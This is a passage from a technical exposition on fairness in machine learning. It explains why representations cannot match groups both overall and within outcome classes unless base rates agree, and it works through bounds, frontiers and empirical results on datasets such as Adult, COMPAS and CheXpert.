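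In Zhao's example, the records have the same Gaussian distribution in both groups, and the outcome is a weighted sum of the record's entries, minus 1 in one group and plus 1 in the other. The outcomes are Gaussian with variance 1 and an average of −1 or +1, depending on the group, so the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' outcomes is 2. The weighted sum matches overall and reaches the bound, with a root-mean-square error of 1 in each group. But it doesn't match within classes, because among people whose outcome is 0, it equals 1 in one group and −1 in the other.

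The same outcomes show that a representation can be informative when there are two groups. Let Z = |Y|, the absolute value of the outcome. The two groups' outcome distributions are mirror images around zero, so |Y| has the same distribution in both. Among people with the same outcome, |Y| is constant, so the groups match there too. Z gives the outcome's distance from zero but not its sign.

### Continuous groups and the Gaussian case

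The protected characteristic can also be continuous, like age. If the outcome is yes/no, the theorem still holds, because it applies to any two ages with different base rates. If the outcome is also continuous, whether the theorem holds depends on how the outcome varies with the characteristic.

The best-understood case is the one in which Z, G and Y are *jointly Gaussian*, meaning that every weighted sum of them has a Gaussian distribution. For such quantities, independence is the same as zero correlation, and conditional independence is the same as zero *partial correlation*, the correlation that remains after adjusting for a third quantity. With ρ for a correlation, the partial correlation of Z and G given Y is

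$$\rho_{ZG\cdot Y}=\frac{\rho_{ZG}-\rho_{ZY}\,\rho_{GY}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{ZY}^2)(1-\rho_{GY}^2)}}.$$

Overall matching makes ρ_ZG zero. Within-class matching makes the numerator of the partial correlation, ρ_ZG − ρ_ZY ρ_GY, zero too, so ρ_ZY ρ_GY = 0. If the outcome correlates with the protected characteristic, ρ_GY is not zero. Then ρ_ZY must be zero, and Z is independent of Y.

For example, suppose age and income have a correlation of 0.5, and a feature has a correlation of 0.4 with income and zero with age. The partial correlation of the feature with age, controlling for income, is −0.25, so among people with the same income, older people tend to have lower values of the feature. Any feature that is correlated with income but not with age overall must be correlated with age once income is held fixed.

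Researchers who study graphical models, which represent dependence between quantities as a network, call this rule *weak transitivity*. If two quantities are independent, and remain independent given a third, then the third is independent of at least one of them. Boege (2022), in *Algebra in probabilistic reasoning*, gives a two-line proof from the covariances and describes the rule geometrically. In the space of possible correlations between three quantities, each condition defines a surface. The surfaces meet in two line segments, one where Z is independent of Y and one where G is independent of Y. *Conditions and Assumptions for Constraint-based Causal Structure Learning* (2021) gives singleton-transitivity as another name for the rule. *Gaussoids are two-antecedental approximations of Gaussian conditional independence structures* (2020) lists it among the gaussoid axioms, the simplest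 inference rules that hold for all Gaussian distributions.

The result holds for any representation Z, Gaussian or not, as long as the outcome and the protected characteristic are Gaussian. Under within-class matching, the share of people with Z in a set S depends only on the outcome y, so we can write it as q(y). Among people with a given value of the characteristic, the overall share is the average of q over a Gaussian distribution of outcomes, whose centre moves as the characteristic changes. Overall matching requires this average to stay the same wherever the centre lies, and only a constant q has this property. With two groups, the average has to match at only two centres, which is why Z = |Y| satisfies both matching conditions when the centres are −1 and +1. It would fail if there were a third group centred at 0.

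The Gaussian result also requires a single outcome. Suppose the outcome consists of income and savings, age correlates with income, and savings are independent of age and income. A representation that records only savings meets both matching conditions and reveals half of the outcome. One protected characteristic again gives too few equations to constrain both parts of the outcome.

### Averages and whole distributions

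If an encoder matches only the averages of some functions of Z, the theorem guarantees just that those averages don't depend on the label. Other functions of Z can still carry information about the label, as Z² did when only the averages of Z matched.

Checking more averages narrows the gap, but no finite number of checks can close it when Z takes infinitely many values. Matsui Smola and Smola prove this by counting equations. If a regulator checks m averages, we can choose m + 2 separate regions of values and raise or lower one group's probability in each region by some percentage. Keeping the m averages unchanged and the total probability at 1 gives m + 1 equations in m + 2 unknown percentages, so some nonzero change always passes every check. If Z takes only d values, however, d − 1 well-chosen checks are enough, which is why comparing the shares of Z = 1 was sufficient for encoders such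 as Φ₁ and Φ₂.

They also tested the gap on real records from Adult, COMPAS and the Californian census data. After they matched the groups so that every input feature had exactly the same average in each, a test based on the Gaussian MMD still distinguished the groups on all three datasets. The p-value was 0.001, the smallest possible with the 999 random reshuffles of the group labels they used.

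Parikh and colleagues tested matching averages on Dutch census data, where the task was to predict whether a person has a high-level occupation and the groups were men and women. They retrained the last layer of a network with a penalty on the difference between the groups' average scores within each class. At the strongest setting they tabulated, this difference fell to zero, from 0.041 among negatives and 0.028 among positives. But the equalized-odds gap rose from 0.055 to 0.081, because the shapes of the score distributions still differed. Matching the whole distribution of scores within each class lowered the gap to 0.024.

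The penalty on averages barely reduced the AUROC, from 0.896 to 0.883. A developer who penalizes only averages may therefore see both penalties reach zero while predictions stay accurate. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the groups' full distributions match neither overall nor within each outcome class.

### The same population

The two conditions must also hold for the same population. Suppose a factory closes in a region where many members of group a live, and the group's base rate falls from 0.6 to 0.4. Repayers and non-repayers in each group have the same kinds of records as before, and the bank keeps the same encoder.

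| | Group a before | Group a after | Group b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Φ₁, share with Z = 1 | 45% | 35% | 45% |
| Φ₂, share with Z = 1 | 56% | 44% | 38% |
| Φ₂, repayers / non-repayers with Z = 1 | 80% / 20% | 80% / 20% | 80% / 20% |

Φ₁ no longer matches across groups overall, but Φ₂ still matches within each outcome class. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove this for changes of base rate in general, as long as the distribution of records given outcome and group stays fixed. Equalized odds then carries over exactly, even for a decision that uses the group or applies a different threshold to each group.

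Demographic parity usually doesn't hold after base rates change. When a group's base rate changes from p to p′, its selection rate changes by (p′ − p)(t − f), where t and f are the decision's true-positive and false-positive rates in that group. Parity still holds only if this product is the same in both groups. For Φ₁, t − f is 0.5 in each group, so parity would still hold if both base rates rose by 10 percentage points, but not if only one did. Asiaee and Aryan conclude that, apart from such coincidences, only an uninformative decision can satisfy demographic parity under two sets of base rates.

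Balancing the training data doesn't escape the theorem, because the base rates still differ among real applicants. Suppose the credit bureau keeps 400 of the 600 repayers and all 400 non-repayers in group a, and all 300 repayers and 300 of the 700 non-repayers in group b. The base rate is now 50% in both groups. Φ₂ marks 50% of each group in the balanced data, so it meets both conditions there and is still informative. But the bank's real applicants have base rates of 0.6 and 0.3, and Φ₂ marks 56% of group a and 38% of group b. An audit on a balanced test set would miss this difference. The same is true if the bureau reweights people instead of removing them.

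Parikh and colleagues measured the effect by training encoders on data with equal base rates in both groups, then evaluating them on data with increasingly unequal base rates. To create the widest gap, they removed 75% of the positives from the group with the lower base rate, which gave gaps between 0.19 and 0.61 across their five tabular datasets.

| Measured on | Equal base rates | Widest gap |
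|---|---|---|
| Selection gap, encoder trained for overall matching | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Selection gap, encoder trained for within-class matching | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Equalized-odds gap, encoder trained for within-class matching | 0.05 | 0.03 |

At equal base rates, the encoder trained for within-class matching seemed to satisfy both criteria. At the widest base-rate gap it still came close to equalized odds, but its selection gap had reached 0.32. The other encoder's selection gap was 0.19, probably because its features were less informative. Under equalized odds, the selection gap is the base-rate gap times t − f, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Parikh and colleagues describe the lost parity as exactly the base-rate gap, which is correct only for a perfect predictor and otherwise too large.

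They created these shifts by removing examples, so the records of people with a given outcome and group could not change. Real shifts are often messier. In one of their own examples, diagnostic criteria change in a way that fits one group better. If the new criteria add milder cases in that group, its positive cases differ from before, and within-class matching fails too. Asiaee and Aryan consider their assumption most plausible when a change comes from people's exposure or baseline risk, as with the factory closure.

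They also propose a way to restore demographic parity without waiting for new outcomes. The bank knows from past data that Φ₂ marks 80% of repayers and 20% of non-repayers in group a. If it now marks 44% of the group, the new base rate must be (0.44 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 0.4. The bank can use these estimates to choose new thresholds for each group. This corrects only one decision rule, because the distribution of Z still differs between the groups and other predictors that use Z can still violate demographic parity.

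### Encoders that use randomness or the group

The proof makes no assumptions about the encoder, so the result holds even for an encoder that takes the true outcome, the group and random numbers as input.

Φ₂ marks 560 people in group a and 380 in group b. Suppose a new encoder keeps those marks but also reads the group column and marks 180 randomly chosen people among the 620 unmarked members of group b. Both groups now have 560 marked people, so they match overall. But 560 of the 620 were non-repayers, so most of the extra marks go to them. In group b, the encoder now marks about 86% of repayers and 43% of non-repayers, compared with 80% and 20% in group a, so the groups no longer match within either outcome class.

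Adding the same random noise to both groups avoids this, but it also removes signal. Matsui Smola and Smola use an encoder that replaces Z with a constant for a random share of people. If Φ₂ sets Z = 0 for a random half of people, it marks 40% of repayers and 10% of non-repayers in both groups, so the groups still match within each class. The selection gap falls from 18 to 9 percentage points, and t − f falls from 0.6 to 0.3. Replacing Z for more people shrinks both in the same proportion, and the gap reaches zero only when Z is the same for everyone.

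## How much label information approximate matching allows

Training on a finite sample never matches two groups exactly, so a developer needs to know how much predictive signal a small mismatch leaves room for. Matsui Smola and Smola answer with a bound that uses two numbers. The number ε is the MMD between the groups' overall distributions of Z, so it is zero under overall matching. The number ρ is the MMD between the groups among positives or among negatives, whichever is larger, so it is zero under within-class matching. If ω_g is the difference between the mean embeddings of positives and negatives in group g, then in each group

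$$\|\omega_g\|\le\frac{\varepsilon+\rho}{|\Delta p|}.$$

Setting ε and ρ to zero gives the exact theorem.

### Where the bound comes from

The proof rearranges the identity that splits the difference between the groups, δ, into differences within each class and the predictive signal. Solving for the signal in group b gives

$$\Delta p\,\omega_b=\delta-p_a\,\delta_1-(1-p_a)\,\delta_0.$$

A sum of vectors is never longer than the sum of their lengths. Since δ has length ε, and δ_1 and δ_0 have length at most ρ, the right side has length at most ε + p_aρ + (1 − p_a)ρ = ε + ρ. Dividing by |Δp| gives the bound for group b, and swapping the groups gives it for group a.

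For a yes/no decision, the vectors again reduce to differences between rates. With s_g, t_g and f_g for the selection rate, true-positive rate and false-positive rate in group g,

$$|t_g-f_g|\le\frac{|s_a-s_b|+\max\big(|t_a-t_b|,\,|f_a-f_b|\big)}{|\Delta p|}.$$

The encoders of the running example, where Δp is 0.3, compare with the bound as follows.

| Encoder | ε (selection gap) | ρ (larger error-rate gap) | Bound on signal | Signal in group a | Signal in group b |
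|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Φ₁ | 0 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Φ₂ | 0.18 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Φ₃ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Φ₅ | 0 | 0.43 | 1.43 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Z = Y | 0.30 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Φ₁, Φ₂ and the perfect predictor lie exactly on the bound. Φ₁ has equal selection rates and unequal error rates, and Φ₂ has the reverse, but both have 3.3 points of signal for each point of mismatch. Φ₃ falls below the bound because its two error-rate gaps differ (0.25 among repayers, 0.21 among non-repayers) and ρ includes only the larger. Matsui Smola and Smola give a sharper version of the bound, which weights the two gaps by the other group's shares of positives and negatives. For Φ₃ in group b, this gives (0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.214)/0.3 = 0.79, which equals its actual signal.

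The bound of 1.43 for Φ₅ is uninformative, since no decision has a signal above 1. In general, the bound for decisions is uninformative once ε + ρ reaches the base-rate gap. *FairSplit* (2026) points out that Zhao and Gordon's bound on error rates similarly becomes uninformative once the selection gap exceeds the base-rate gap.

A developer can bound the signal of every downstream predictor, not just a single decision, by measuring ε and ρ as total variation distances. This works because the inequality for decisions holds for every set S of approved values, and each gap in it is at most the corresponding total variation distance. If those distances add up to 0.05 in the running example, no predictor that sees only Z can have a signal above 0.17 in either group.

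A checklist of criteria gives a much weaker limit. Suppose a score satisfies, both overall and within each class, the m criteria that capture the most variation in the pooled scores. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that, with a suitable kernel, its signal is at most 2/(√(m+1)·|Δp|), where a perfect score has a signal of 1. At a base-rate gap of 0.3, this bound is above 1, and so excludes nothing, until m reaches 44. At the gap of 0.086 in the Californian census data, m has to reach 540.

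### Reaching the bound

Φ₂ lies on the bound because it matches within each class, which makes ε equal to |Δp| times the signal.

The developer can reach a lower point on the line with the encoder described earlier, which replaces Z with a constant for a random share of people. The constant part cancels when we subtract one distribution from another, so ε and the signal shrink by the same factor and ρ stays at zero.

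The bank can reduce the selection gap from the 18 percentage points that Φ₂ produces to 5 by keeping the mark from Φ₂ for a random 27.8% of people and setting Z = 0 for the rest. It then marks 15.6% of group a and 10.6% of group b, and in both groups it marks 22.2% of repayers and 5.6% of non-repayers. The signal is 0.167, which equals 0.05/0.3, the most that any representation with a total violation of 0.05 can have.

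The data limit how much signal the construction's starting point can have. The *separated maximum* is the largest signal available under exact within-class matching, or separation. Up to that value, the best trade-off between ε + ρ and signal is a straight line through zero. Beyond it, more signal requires some violation of within-class matching, and the shape of the trade-off depends on the data.

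The label signal falls gradually to zero as matching becomes exact. Each percentage point of violation restores 1/|Δp| points of signal, where Δp is the difference in base rates between the groups. When base rates differ only a little, a small violation therefore restores a lot of signal.

### What the bound implies for errors

Most users care about errors more than about t − f. Take a decision with the same true-positive rate t and false-positive rate f in both groups, and let p be the base rate of the whole population. Its error rate is p(1 − t) + (1 − p)f, which is at least min(p, 1 − p) × (1 − |t − f|). Under equal error rates, |t − f| is the selection gap divided by |Δp|, so

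$$P(\hat Y\ne Y)\;\ge\;\min(p,\,1-p)\left(1-\frac{|s_a-s_b|}{|\Delta p|}\right).$$

In the running example p is 0.45, and Φ₂ has a selection gap of 0.18, so its error rate must be at least 0.45 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.18. Its actual error rate is 0.20. A bank that approved 60% of the repayers in each group and nobody else would approve 36% of one group and 18% of the other, which gives the same selection gap and an error rate of exactly 0.18. If the bank narrows the gap to 0.05, the minimum error rate rises to 0.375, close to the 0.45 it would get by lending to nobody. At a gap of 0.05, Zhao and Gordon's bound, which does not require equal error rates, allows an average error as low as 0.125.

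Adult shows how much the extra condition matters on real data. With an adversary weight of 5, Zhao and Gordon's network had a selection gap of 0.032 and an error rate of 0.166. About 24.6% of people in Adult are high earners, and that share differs by 0.197 between men and women. Any decision with the same selection gap and equal false positive and false negative rates for men and women must therefore have an error rate of at least 0.246 × (1 − 0.032/0.197) ≈ 0.206. Their network's error was lower only because its false positive or false negative rates differed between men and women.

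### Three datasets

Matsui Smola and Smola estimated how well a score can separate positives from negatives in each group of their three datasets. These estimates and the datasets' base-rate gaps are enough to calculate what the bound permits.

| | Adult | COMPAS | Californian census |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate gap | 0.199 | 0.132 | 0.086 |
| Most signal at a total violation of 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
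| Best signal in the harder-to-predict group | 0.633 | 0.306 | 0.636 |
| Best signal in the easier-to-predict group | 0.730 | 0.369 | 0.644 |
| Violation needed to keep the harder group's best signal | 0.126 | 0.040 | 0.055 |

On the census data, allowing a selection gap of 5 percentage points with equal error rates is enough to keep 91% of the best signal in the harder-to-predict group. On COMPAS, the bound at a gap of 0.05 is higher than the best signal in either group, so the weak score is what limits the signal there. On either dataset, exact matching would remove a violation of about 4 to 6 points but lose all information about the label, which seems a poor tradeoff.

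On Adult, a total violation of 0.05 allows only 40% of the harder group's best signal, and keeping all of it takes a selection gap of nearly 13 points. Few people would call that nearly matched, given that only about 11% of women in Adult are high earners. The violation needed is the base-rate gap times the signal, so COMPAS needs the smallest violation partly because its outcome is so hard to predict.

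Other incompatible fairness criteria also become much easier to satisfy together when small gaps are allowed. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes an earlier study of 18 datasets that allowed small disparities and found many models that were approximately fair by metrics that cannot all hold exactly.

### Computing the frontier for decisions

The straight line depends only on Δp. How far up it a bank can go, and what happens beyond, depends on the score. Matsui Smola and Smola compute the whole frontier with a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are weighted sums:

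1. Estimate each person's probability of a positive outcome, using a model that was not trained on that person.
2. In each group g, let the decision rule draw a threshold at random, picking threshold k with probability w_{g,k}, and approve everyone whose score is above it.
3. For a violation budget β, choose the probabilities that maximise the signal in one group,

$$\max_{w}\;\sum_k w_{g,k}\,(t_{g,k}-f_{g,k})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\varepsilon+\rho\le\beta,$$

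where t_{g,k} and f_{g,k} are the rates that threshold k gives in group g.

The problem is linear because the rates of a randomised rule are averages of the rates at each threshold. An absolute gap becomes linear when we write it as two inequalities. Solving the problem for many values of β traces the frontier.

Randomisation matters because the program may have to equalise two rates at once. Changing a single threshold moves t and f together along a fixed curve, and the curves of the two groups rarely pass through the same useful point. Randomising between thresholds also lets the bank reach every point below each curve. With a single fairness score, randomisation is unnecessary. Wilms and Heitz (2026) prove in *Fairness vs Performance* that the best trade-offs between a decision maker's utility and that score come from a fixed rule for each group, based on the estimated probability of success.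 For some fairness scores, the best rule even favours people with a lower probability of success.

Matsui Smola and Smola ran the program on ten random splits of each of the three datasets. They used gradient-boosted trees for the scores on Adult and the census data, and a neural network on COMPAS. In all 30 runs, the most informative rule under exact within-class matching had the same signal as the best threshold rule in the harder-to-predict group. Equal error rates therefore did not reduce that group's signal, but the other group's signal had to fall to the same level, from 0.730 to 0.633 on Adult and from 0.369 to 0.306 on COMPAS. Any signal beyond this level came only from the easier-to-predict group.

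This is a finding about these scores, not a theorem. Suppose the best signal in group a flags half of the positives and no negatives, and the best signal in group b flags every positive and 40% of the negatives. Their signals are 0.5 and 0.6. The most informative pair of rates that both groups can reach is t = 0.625 and f = 0.25. The bank reaches these rates by approving everyone flagged in group a plus a random quarter of the rest of that group, and a random 62.5% of those flagged in group b. Equalizing error rates therefore lowers the signal to 0.375 in both groups. The 30 runs also provide less evidence than 30 independent tests would, because the ten splits reuse the same people.

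A rule matched exactly on the rows used to choose it will not match exactly on new people. On held-out rows, the violation at the separated maximum was 1.09 times what the line predicts on Adult, 1.005 times on the census data and 1.87 times on COMPAS. The COMPAS result is weak evidence for or against the prediction, because the dataset has only 5,278 rows and a test that small would have accepted a rule with about 2.4 times the predicted violation. In the running example, if an encoder marks repayers at a true rate of 80% in both groups, the measured difference between 600 repayers in one group and 300 in the other has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. An auditor with a violation budget of 0.05 could easily mistake this noise for a violation.

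*Exponentiated gradient*, a standard training method that repeatedly reweights examples to satisfy fairness constraints, did slightly better than the program's frontier on held-out census rows, so that frontier is not an absolute limit either. Only the straight line is a limit for every rule on every sample.

The program also leaves implicit a choice about whose loss counts, because it maximises one group's signal at a time. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) instead treats the two groups' losses and the disparity between them as three separate quantities. A rule is on its frontier if no other rule does at least as well on all three and better on at least one. A rule that worsens predictions for the group that is easier to predict, without improving them for the other group, can be on the frontier only if it reduces the disparity.

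### Frontiers measured in bits

Several recent papers replace t − f with mutual information, and most of them restrict only one of the two kinds of mismatch. Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, measures usefulness as I(Ŷ;Y), where Ŷ is a model's prediction, and violation of within-class matching as I(Ŷ;G|Y). A perfect predictor has no such violation, so the frontier can start well above zero usefulness, whereas the line for both conditions together starts at zero.

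Xu proves that the frontier is concave if the developer may pick between two predictors at random and record which one made each prediction. Each further cut of the same size in the violation then loses at least as much usefulness as the previous one. How quickly these losses grow depends on the data. On Bank, a dataset of about 45,000 records, almost all the usefulness survived at a very small violation, but removing the rest of the violation reduced usefulness sharply. On Adult and COMPAS, little usefulness was lost even as the violation fell to zero, which fits the finding that exact within-class matching does not reduce usefulness for the harder-to-predict group on those datasets.

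Xu also found that frontiers computed from decisions alone can miss dependence on the group. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, several methods had small violations after a threshold turned their predicted probabilities into yes/no decisions, but the probabilities still depended strongly on the group. A bank that received such probabilities could use the group information in them.

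For overall matching, Zamani, Changizi and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint*, let the representation Z reveal at most κ bits about the group and also limit how much of the record it may keep. They prove that Z can carry at most H(Y|G) + κ bits about the outcome, which is 0.926 + κ in the running example. This bound is loose in the example, since even the best encoder under exact overall matching keeps only 0.693 bits. Their designs reach the bound when the outcome determines the group and the limit on how much of the record Z may keep is generous. With a yes/no outcome and two groups, the outcome determines the group only if everyone in one group repays and nobody in the other does.

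They also describe a case in which overall matching alone removes all information about the outcome. Suppose the record is a single yes/no entry, such as whether the person has a savings account, and "yes" is more common in one group. An encoder that sees only this entry must ignore it to make Z independent of the group. Allowing Z to leak a little information about the group preserves some information about the outcome. Like Matsui Smola and Smola, they keep the leak within its limit by replacing the representation with a constant for a random share of people.

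The equalized-odds design by Zamani and colleagues comes closest to restricting both conditions, because it requires exact matching within each outcome class and limits the overall mismatch. For each value of Z, the mix of groups among people with that value must stay close to the mix in the population. If c is the limit on this mismatch, the information Z carries about the outcome grows only as c². In their numerical example, raising c from 0.005 to 0.05 raises the information from about 0.0002 to 0.0185 bits, which is still only 2% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

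This seems to conflict with a signal that grows in proportion to the violation, but the two results measure different things. Here are two representations of the running example that match within each class and have the same selection gap, 0.02:

- **Reveal a few outcomes.** Z gives the true outcome for a random 6.7% of people and the value "unknown" for everyone else.
- **Reveal a little about everyone.** Z splits the population in half, with a repayment rate of 48.3% in one half and 41.7% in the other.

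Both representations have a total variation signal of 0.067, so both lie on the line. But revealing a few outcomes provides 0.066 bits about repayment, about twenty times as much as the 0.003 bits from the other representation. The limit on each value of Z rules out revealing a few outcomes, because two thirds of the people with a revealed repayment belong to group a. In the other representation, group a makes up 51% of one half and 49% of the other. The total violation alone therefore does not determine how much label information survives, or how much the representation reveals about any one person.

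### Amounts and altered data

*Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) deals with predictions that are amounts instead of yes/no decisions, and measures the tolerance by the Wasserstein distance between the groups' predictions. A positive tolerance lets the groups' distributions of predictions differ, so the task is to choose a separate adjusted distribution for each group. The paper covers only overall matching, so it extends ε to amounts but has no counterpart to ρ.

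Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, change the data instead of accepting a violation. They look for the distribution closest to the original on which the most accurate classifier is already exactly fair, however the user weights different errors. For a single normally distributed feature, they prove that such a distribution must have the same ratio of positives to negatives in both groups, which makes Δp zero and removes the conflict in the altered data. As with balanced training data, the real applicants keep their original base rates, so the conflict returns when a bank applies the classifier to them.

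## What trained encoders keep and remove

Parikh and colleagues measured how closely trained encoders match the groups and what information they lose in doing so. They trained some encoders for overall matching and others for within-class matching on the same data.

### Each condition by itself

The researchers used five tabular datasets and two diagnoses from CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. The diagnoses were edema (fluid in the lungs) and an enlarged heart. To make the base rates differ more, the researchers removed half of the positive cases from the group with the lower rate. Their main method, fair normalizing flows, uses invertible networks, which let a developer calculate the probability of every output. Each group has its own network, and training pushes the two output distributions together, either overall or within each outcome class.

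Each cell below lists the results for no matching, overall matching and within-class matching, in that order, averaged over three training runs at the strongest penalty. The base-rate gaps come from the training data for the tabular datasets and the test data for the X-rays.

| Task | Base-rate gap | AUROC | Selection gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.25 | 0.89 / 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.40 / 0.04 / 0.17 | 0.28 / 0.40 / 0.08 |
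| Dutch census | 0.42 | 0.90 / 0.71 / 0.89 | 0.30 / 0.01 / 0.27 | 0.05 / 0.31 / 0.03 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.54 | 0.85 / 0.67 / 0.85 | 0.43 / 0.05 / 0.40 | 0.20 / 0.28 / 0.28 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.68 / 0.75 | 0.07 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.08 / 0.14 / 0.01 |
| COMPAS | 0.30 | 0.71 / 0.64 / 0.69 | 0.21 / 0.02 / 0.10 | 0.15 / 0.11 / 0.04 |
| Edema | 0.10 | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.15 / 0.01 / 0.05 | 0.10 / 0.05 / 0.02 |
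| Enlarged heart | 0.08 | 0.85 / 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.13 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.09 / 0.05 / 0.01 |

Matching representations overall cut the selection gap to 0.05 or less on every task. On the tabular data it lowered the AUROC by 0.07 to 0.19, and on four of the five datasets it also widened the equalized-odds gap. Matching within each outcome class lowered the AUROC by at most 0.03 but left much of the selection gap in place. On the Dutch data, for example, the selection gap was still 0.27, which is the gap that a base-rate gap of 0.42 produces when a decision has a signal of about 0.64.

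Within-class matching narrowed the equalized-odds gap on every task except Communities and Crime. That dataset has only 400 test rows, and its results varied widely between training runs.

The within-class results need some caution because the paper's list of individual runs disagrees with its averages. For Adult, the list gives equalized-odds gaps of 0.41, 0.41 and 0.48, but the average in the table above is 0.08. For COMPAS, it gives 0.12 in every run, but the average is 0.04. Two other tables in the paper are consistent with the averages, so the list may describe a different configuration. For overall matching, the individual runs and the averages agree.

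Overall matching also made each group's scores wrong on average, because it gives groups with different base rates the same average score. On the Dutch data, women's scores averaged 22 percentage points higher than the share of women with a high-level occupation, and men's averaged 22 points too low. Together these errors are about as large as the base-rate gap.

### Group information that remained

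Parikh and colleagues tested the matching with *probes*, which are classifiers trained to predict the group from the finished representation Z. They used logistic regression, boosted trees and three small neural networks, and reported the highest AUROC among them. A perfectly matched representation would give 0.5. They ran the probes on everyone together and then within each outcome class. The table uses the same order within each cell as before.

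| Task | Best probe, everyone | Best probe, within a class |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.93 / 0.58 / 0.62 | 0.99 / 0.85 / 0.55 |
| Dutch census | 0.77 / 0.52 / 0.68 | 0.77 / 0.79 / 0.56 |
| COMPAS | 0.68 / 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.65 / 0.63 / 0.54 |
| Edema | 0.98 / 0.62 / 0.60 | 0.98 / 0.63 / 0.59 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.98 / 0.64 / 0.62 | 0.98 / 0.65 / 0.62 |

No encoder reached exact matching of either kind. On the Dutch data, overall matching hid people's sex almost completely from a probe applied to everyone, but a probe applied to people with the same outcome did slightly better than before (0.79 instead of 0.77). The theorem implies a leak like this whenever the representation stays informative about the outcome. Similarly, within-class matching cannot bring the probe applied to everyone down to 0.5. On the Dutch data, a probe given only the true outcome could reach (1 + 0.42)/2 = 0.71.

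The flows also estimate the total variation distance between the groups, which is an upper bound on the selection gap of any predictor on Z. After overall matching, the estimate was 0.023 on the Dutch data, 0.096 on Adult and 0.125 on COMPAS. The one predictor trained on COMPAS had a selection gap of only 0.02, but another predictor on the same features could have a gap of up to 0.125. These estimates are only as accurate as the flows' model of how the records are distributed.

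Adversarial training did much worse on the X-rays. Parikh and colleagues tried eight adversary strengths, and probes could still recover the patient's sex. In the edema results they tabulate, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.98 after ordinary training. The diagnosis was as accurate as after ordinary training, and the selection gap fell from 0.15 to 0.07. So one predictor's decisions became more equal even though the representation kept nearly all the information about sex.

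### Why deterministic networks leak

In *10 Years of Fair Representations*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) give a reason why group information is so hard to remove. If an encoder never gives two different records the same Z, then Z determines the record and contains everything the record reveals about the group, so I(Z;G) = I(X;G). They argue that this holds for every deterministic network whose layers use a one-to-one function such as tanh. This is too strong as stated, since a network whose weights are all zero gives everyone the same Z. The result requires weights that give different records different Z, as they usually do when there are finitely many records.

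Training such a network can push the groups so close together that most classifiers fail to separate them, but the representation still contains the group information, as in the earlier example of a number whose last decimal reveals the group. An encoder can avoid this by adding random noise or rounding its output coarsely, because different records can then share a value of Z.

One study tested eight methods for removing group information from representations on six datasets, using about 225,000 model fits. It then ran another 110,000 fits with automated machine learning, which searches through many kinds of models and settings, to try to predict the group from the representations. For the four methods that use noise or rounding, these predictions were little better than chance once the fairness penalty was strong. One of the four uses rounding without noise, so rounding alone seems to be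 enough to prevent this search from recovering the group. For the four deterministic methods, which included adversarial training and the prototypes of Zemel and colleagues, the predictions stayed well above chance at many or all penalty weights.

The eight methods looked about equally good when judged only by accuracy and selection gaps. On COMPAS, adversarial training led to mostly fair decisions, but its features still contained information about the defendant's group. Cerrato and colleagues suggest that this happens because a weak final classifier has a small selection gap whatever the features contain.

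Noise in an encoder protects people only if each person is encoded once. Parikh and colleagues trained a noisy encoder with an MMD penalty on edema, and probes were close to chance (0.50 to 0.54) when they saw one output per patient. The encoder failed the test when the probes saw the average output or several outputs for the same patient, because averaging removes the noise. Z includes every output that a bank or hospital holds for one person, so an encoder that matches the groups on one output may not match them on ten.

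### What a probe at chance level proves

A probe that fails to find the group shows only that this kind of probe, trained on this much data, could not find it. Parikh and colleagues ran an exploratory study of 51 configurations on edema, with one training run each, and the choice of probe mattered a lot. These are some of the results:

| Method | AUROC for edema | Best probe AUROC for sex |
|---|---|---|
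| Ordinary training | 0.840 | 0.961 |
| LEACE (removes what a linear probe can use) | 0.836–0.838 | 0.962–0.963 |
| LEACE on random nonlinear features | 0.818–0.836 | 0.831–0.905 |
| Matching the groups' moments | 0.832–0.839 | 0.650–0.853 |
| MMD penalty | 0.802–0.819 | 0.514–0.650 |
| Obliviator (nonlinear removal) | 0.749–0.759 | 0.500–0.514 |
| Same output for everyone | 0.500 | 0.502 |

After LEACE was applied to random features, linear probes predicted the patient's sex at near chance, but nonlinear probes recovered it easily. The methods that hid sex from every probe also made the diagnosis less accurate. Parikh and colleagues warn against judging any of these methods from one exploratory run.

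Matching averages is a weak guarantee for the same reason. *FairSplit* describes an encoder that splits its features into one part for prediction and another that absorbs information about the group. It proves a bound on the difference between the groups' average outputs, but the bound applies only to a linear classifier and measures dependence with a linear kernel, which compares only averages. The method uses a Gaussian kernel in training, which responds to differences of any kind, but it penalises only overall mismatch.

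Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no finite list of checks escapes this problem. Each check compares the average of some function of Z between the groups. In terms of mean embeddings, check i has a direction vᵢ, and its result is the dot product ⟨vᵢ, δ⟩, where δ is the difference between the groups' mean embeddings. Suppose all m results are zero but the distributions differ. With a characteristic kernel δ is then not zero, and we can define one more check with the direction

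$$v_{m+1}=\frac{\delta}{\|\delta\|},\qquad \langle v_{m+1},\delta\rangle=\|\delta\|=\mathrm{MMD}.$$

The new direction is at right angles to all the earlier ones, because each of them has a dot product of zero with δ. So the new check fails by the full MMD between the groups. This holds even if the base rates are equal, whereas the result about losing the label requires unequal base rates.

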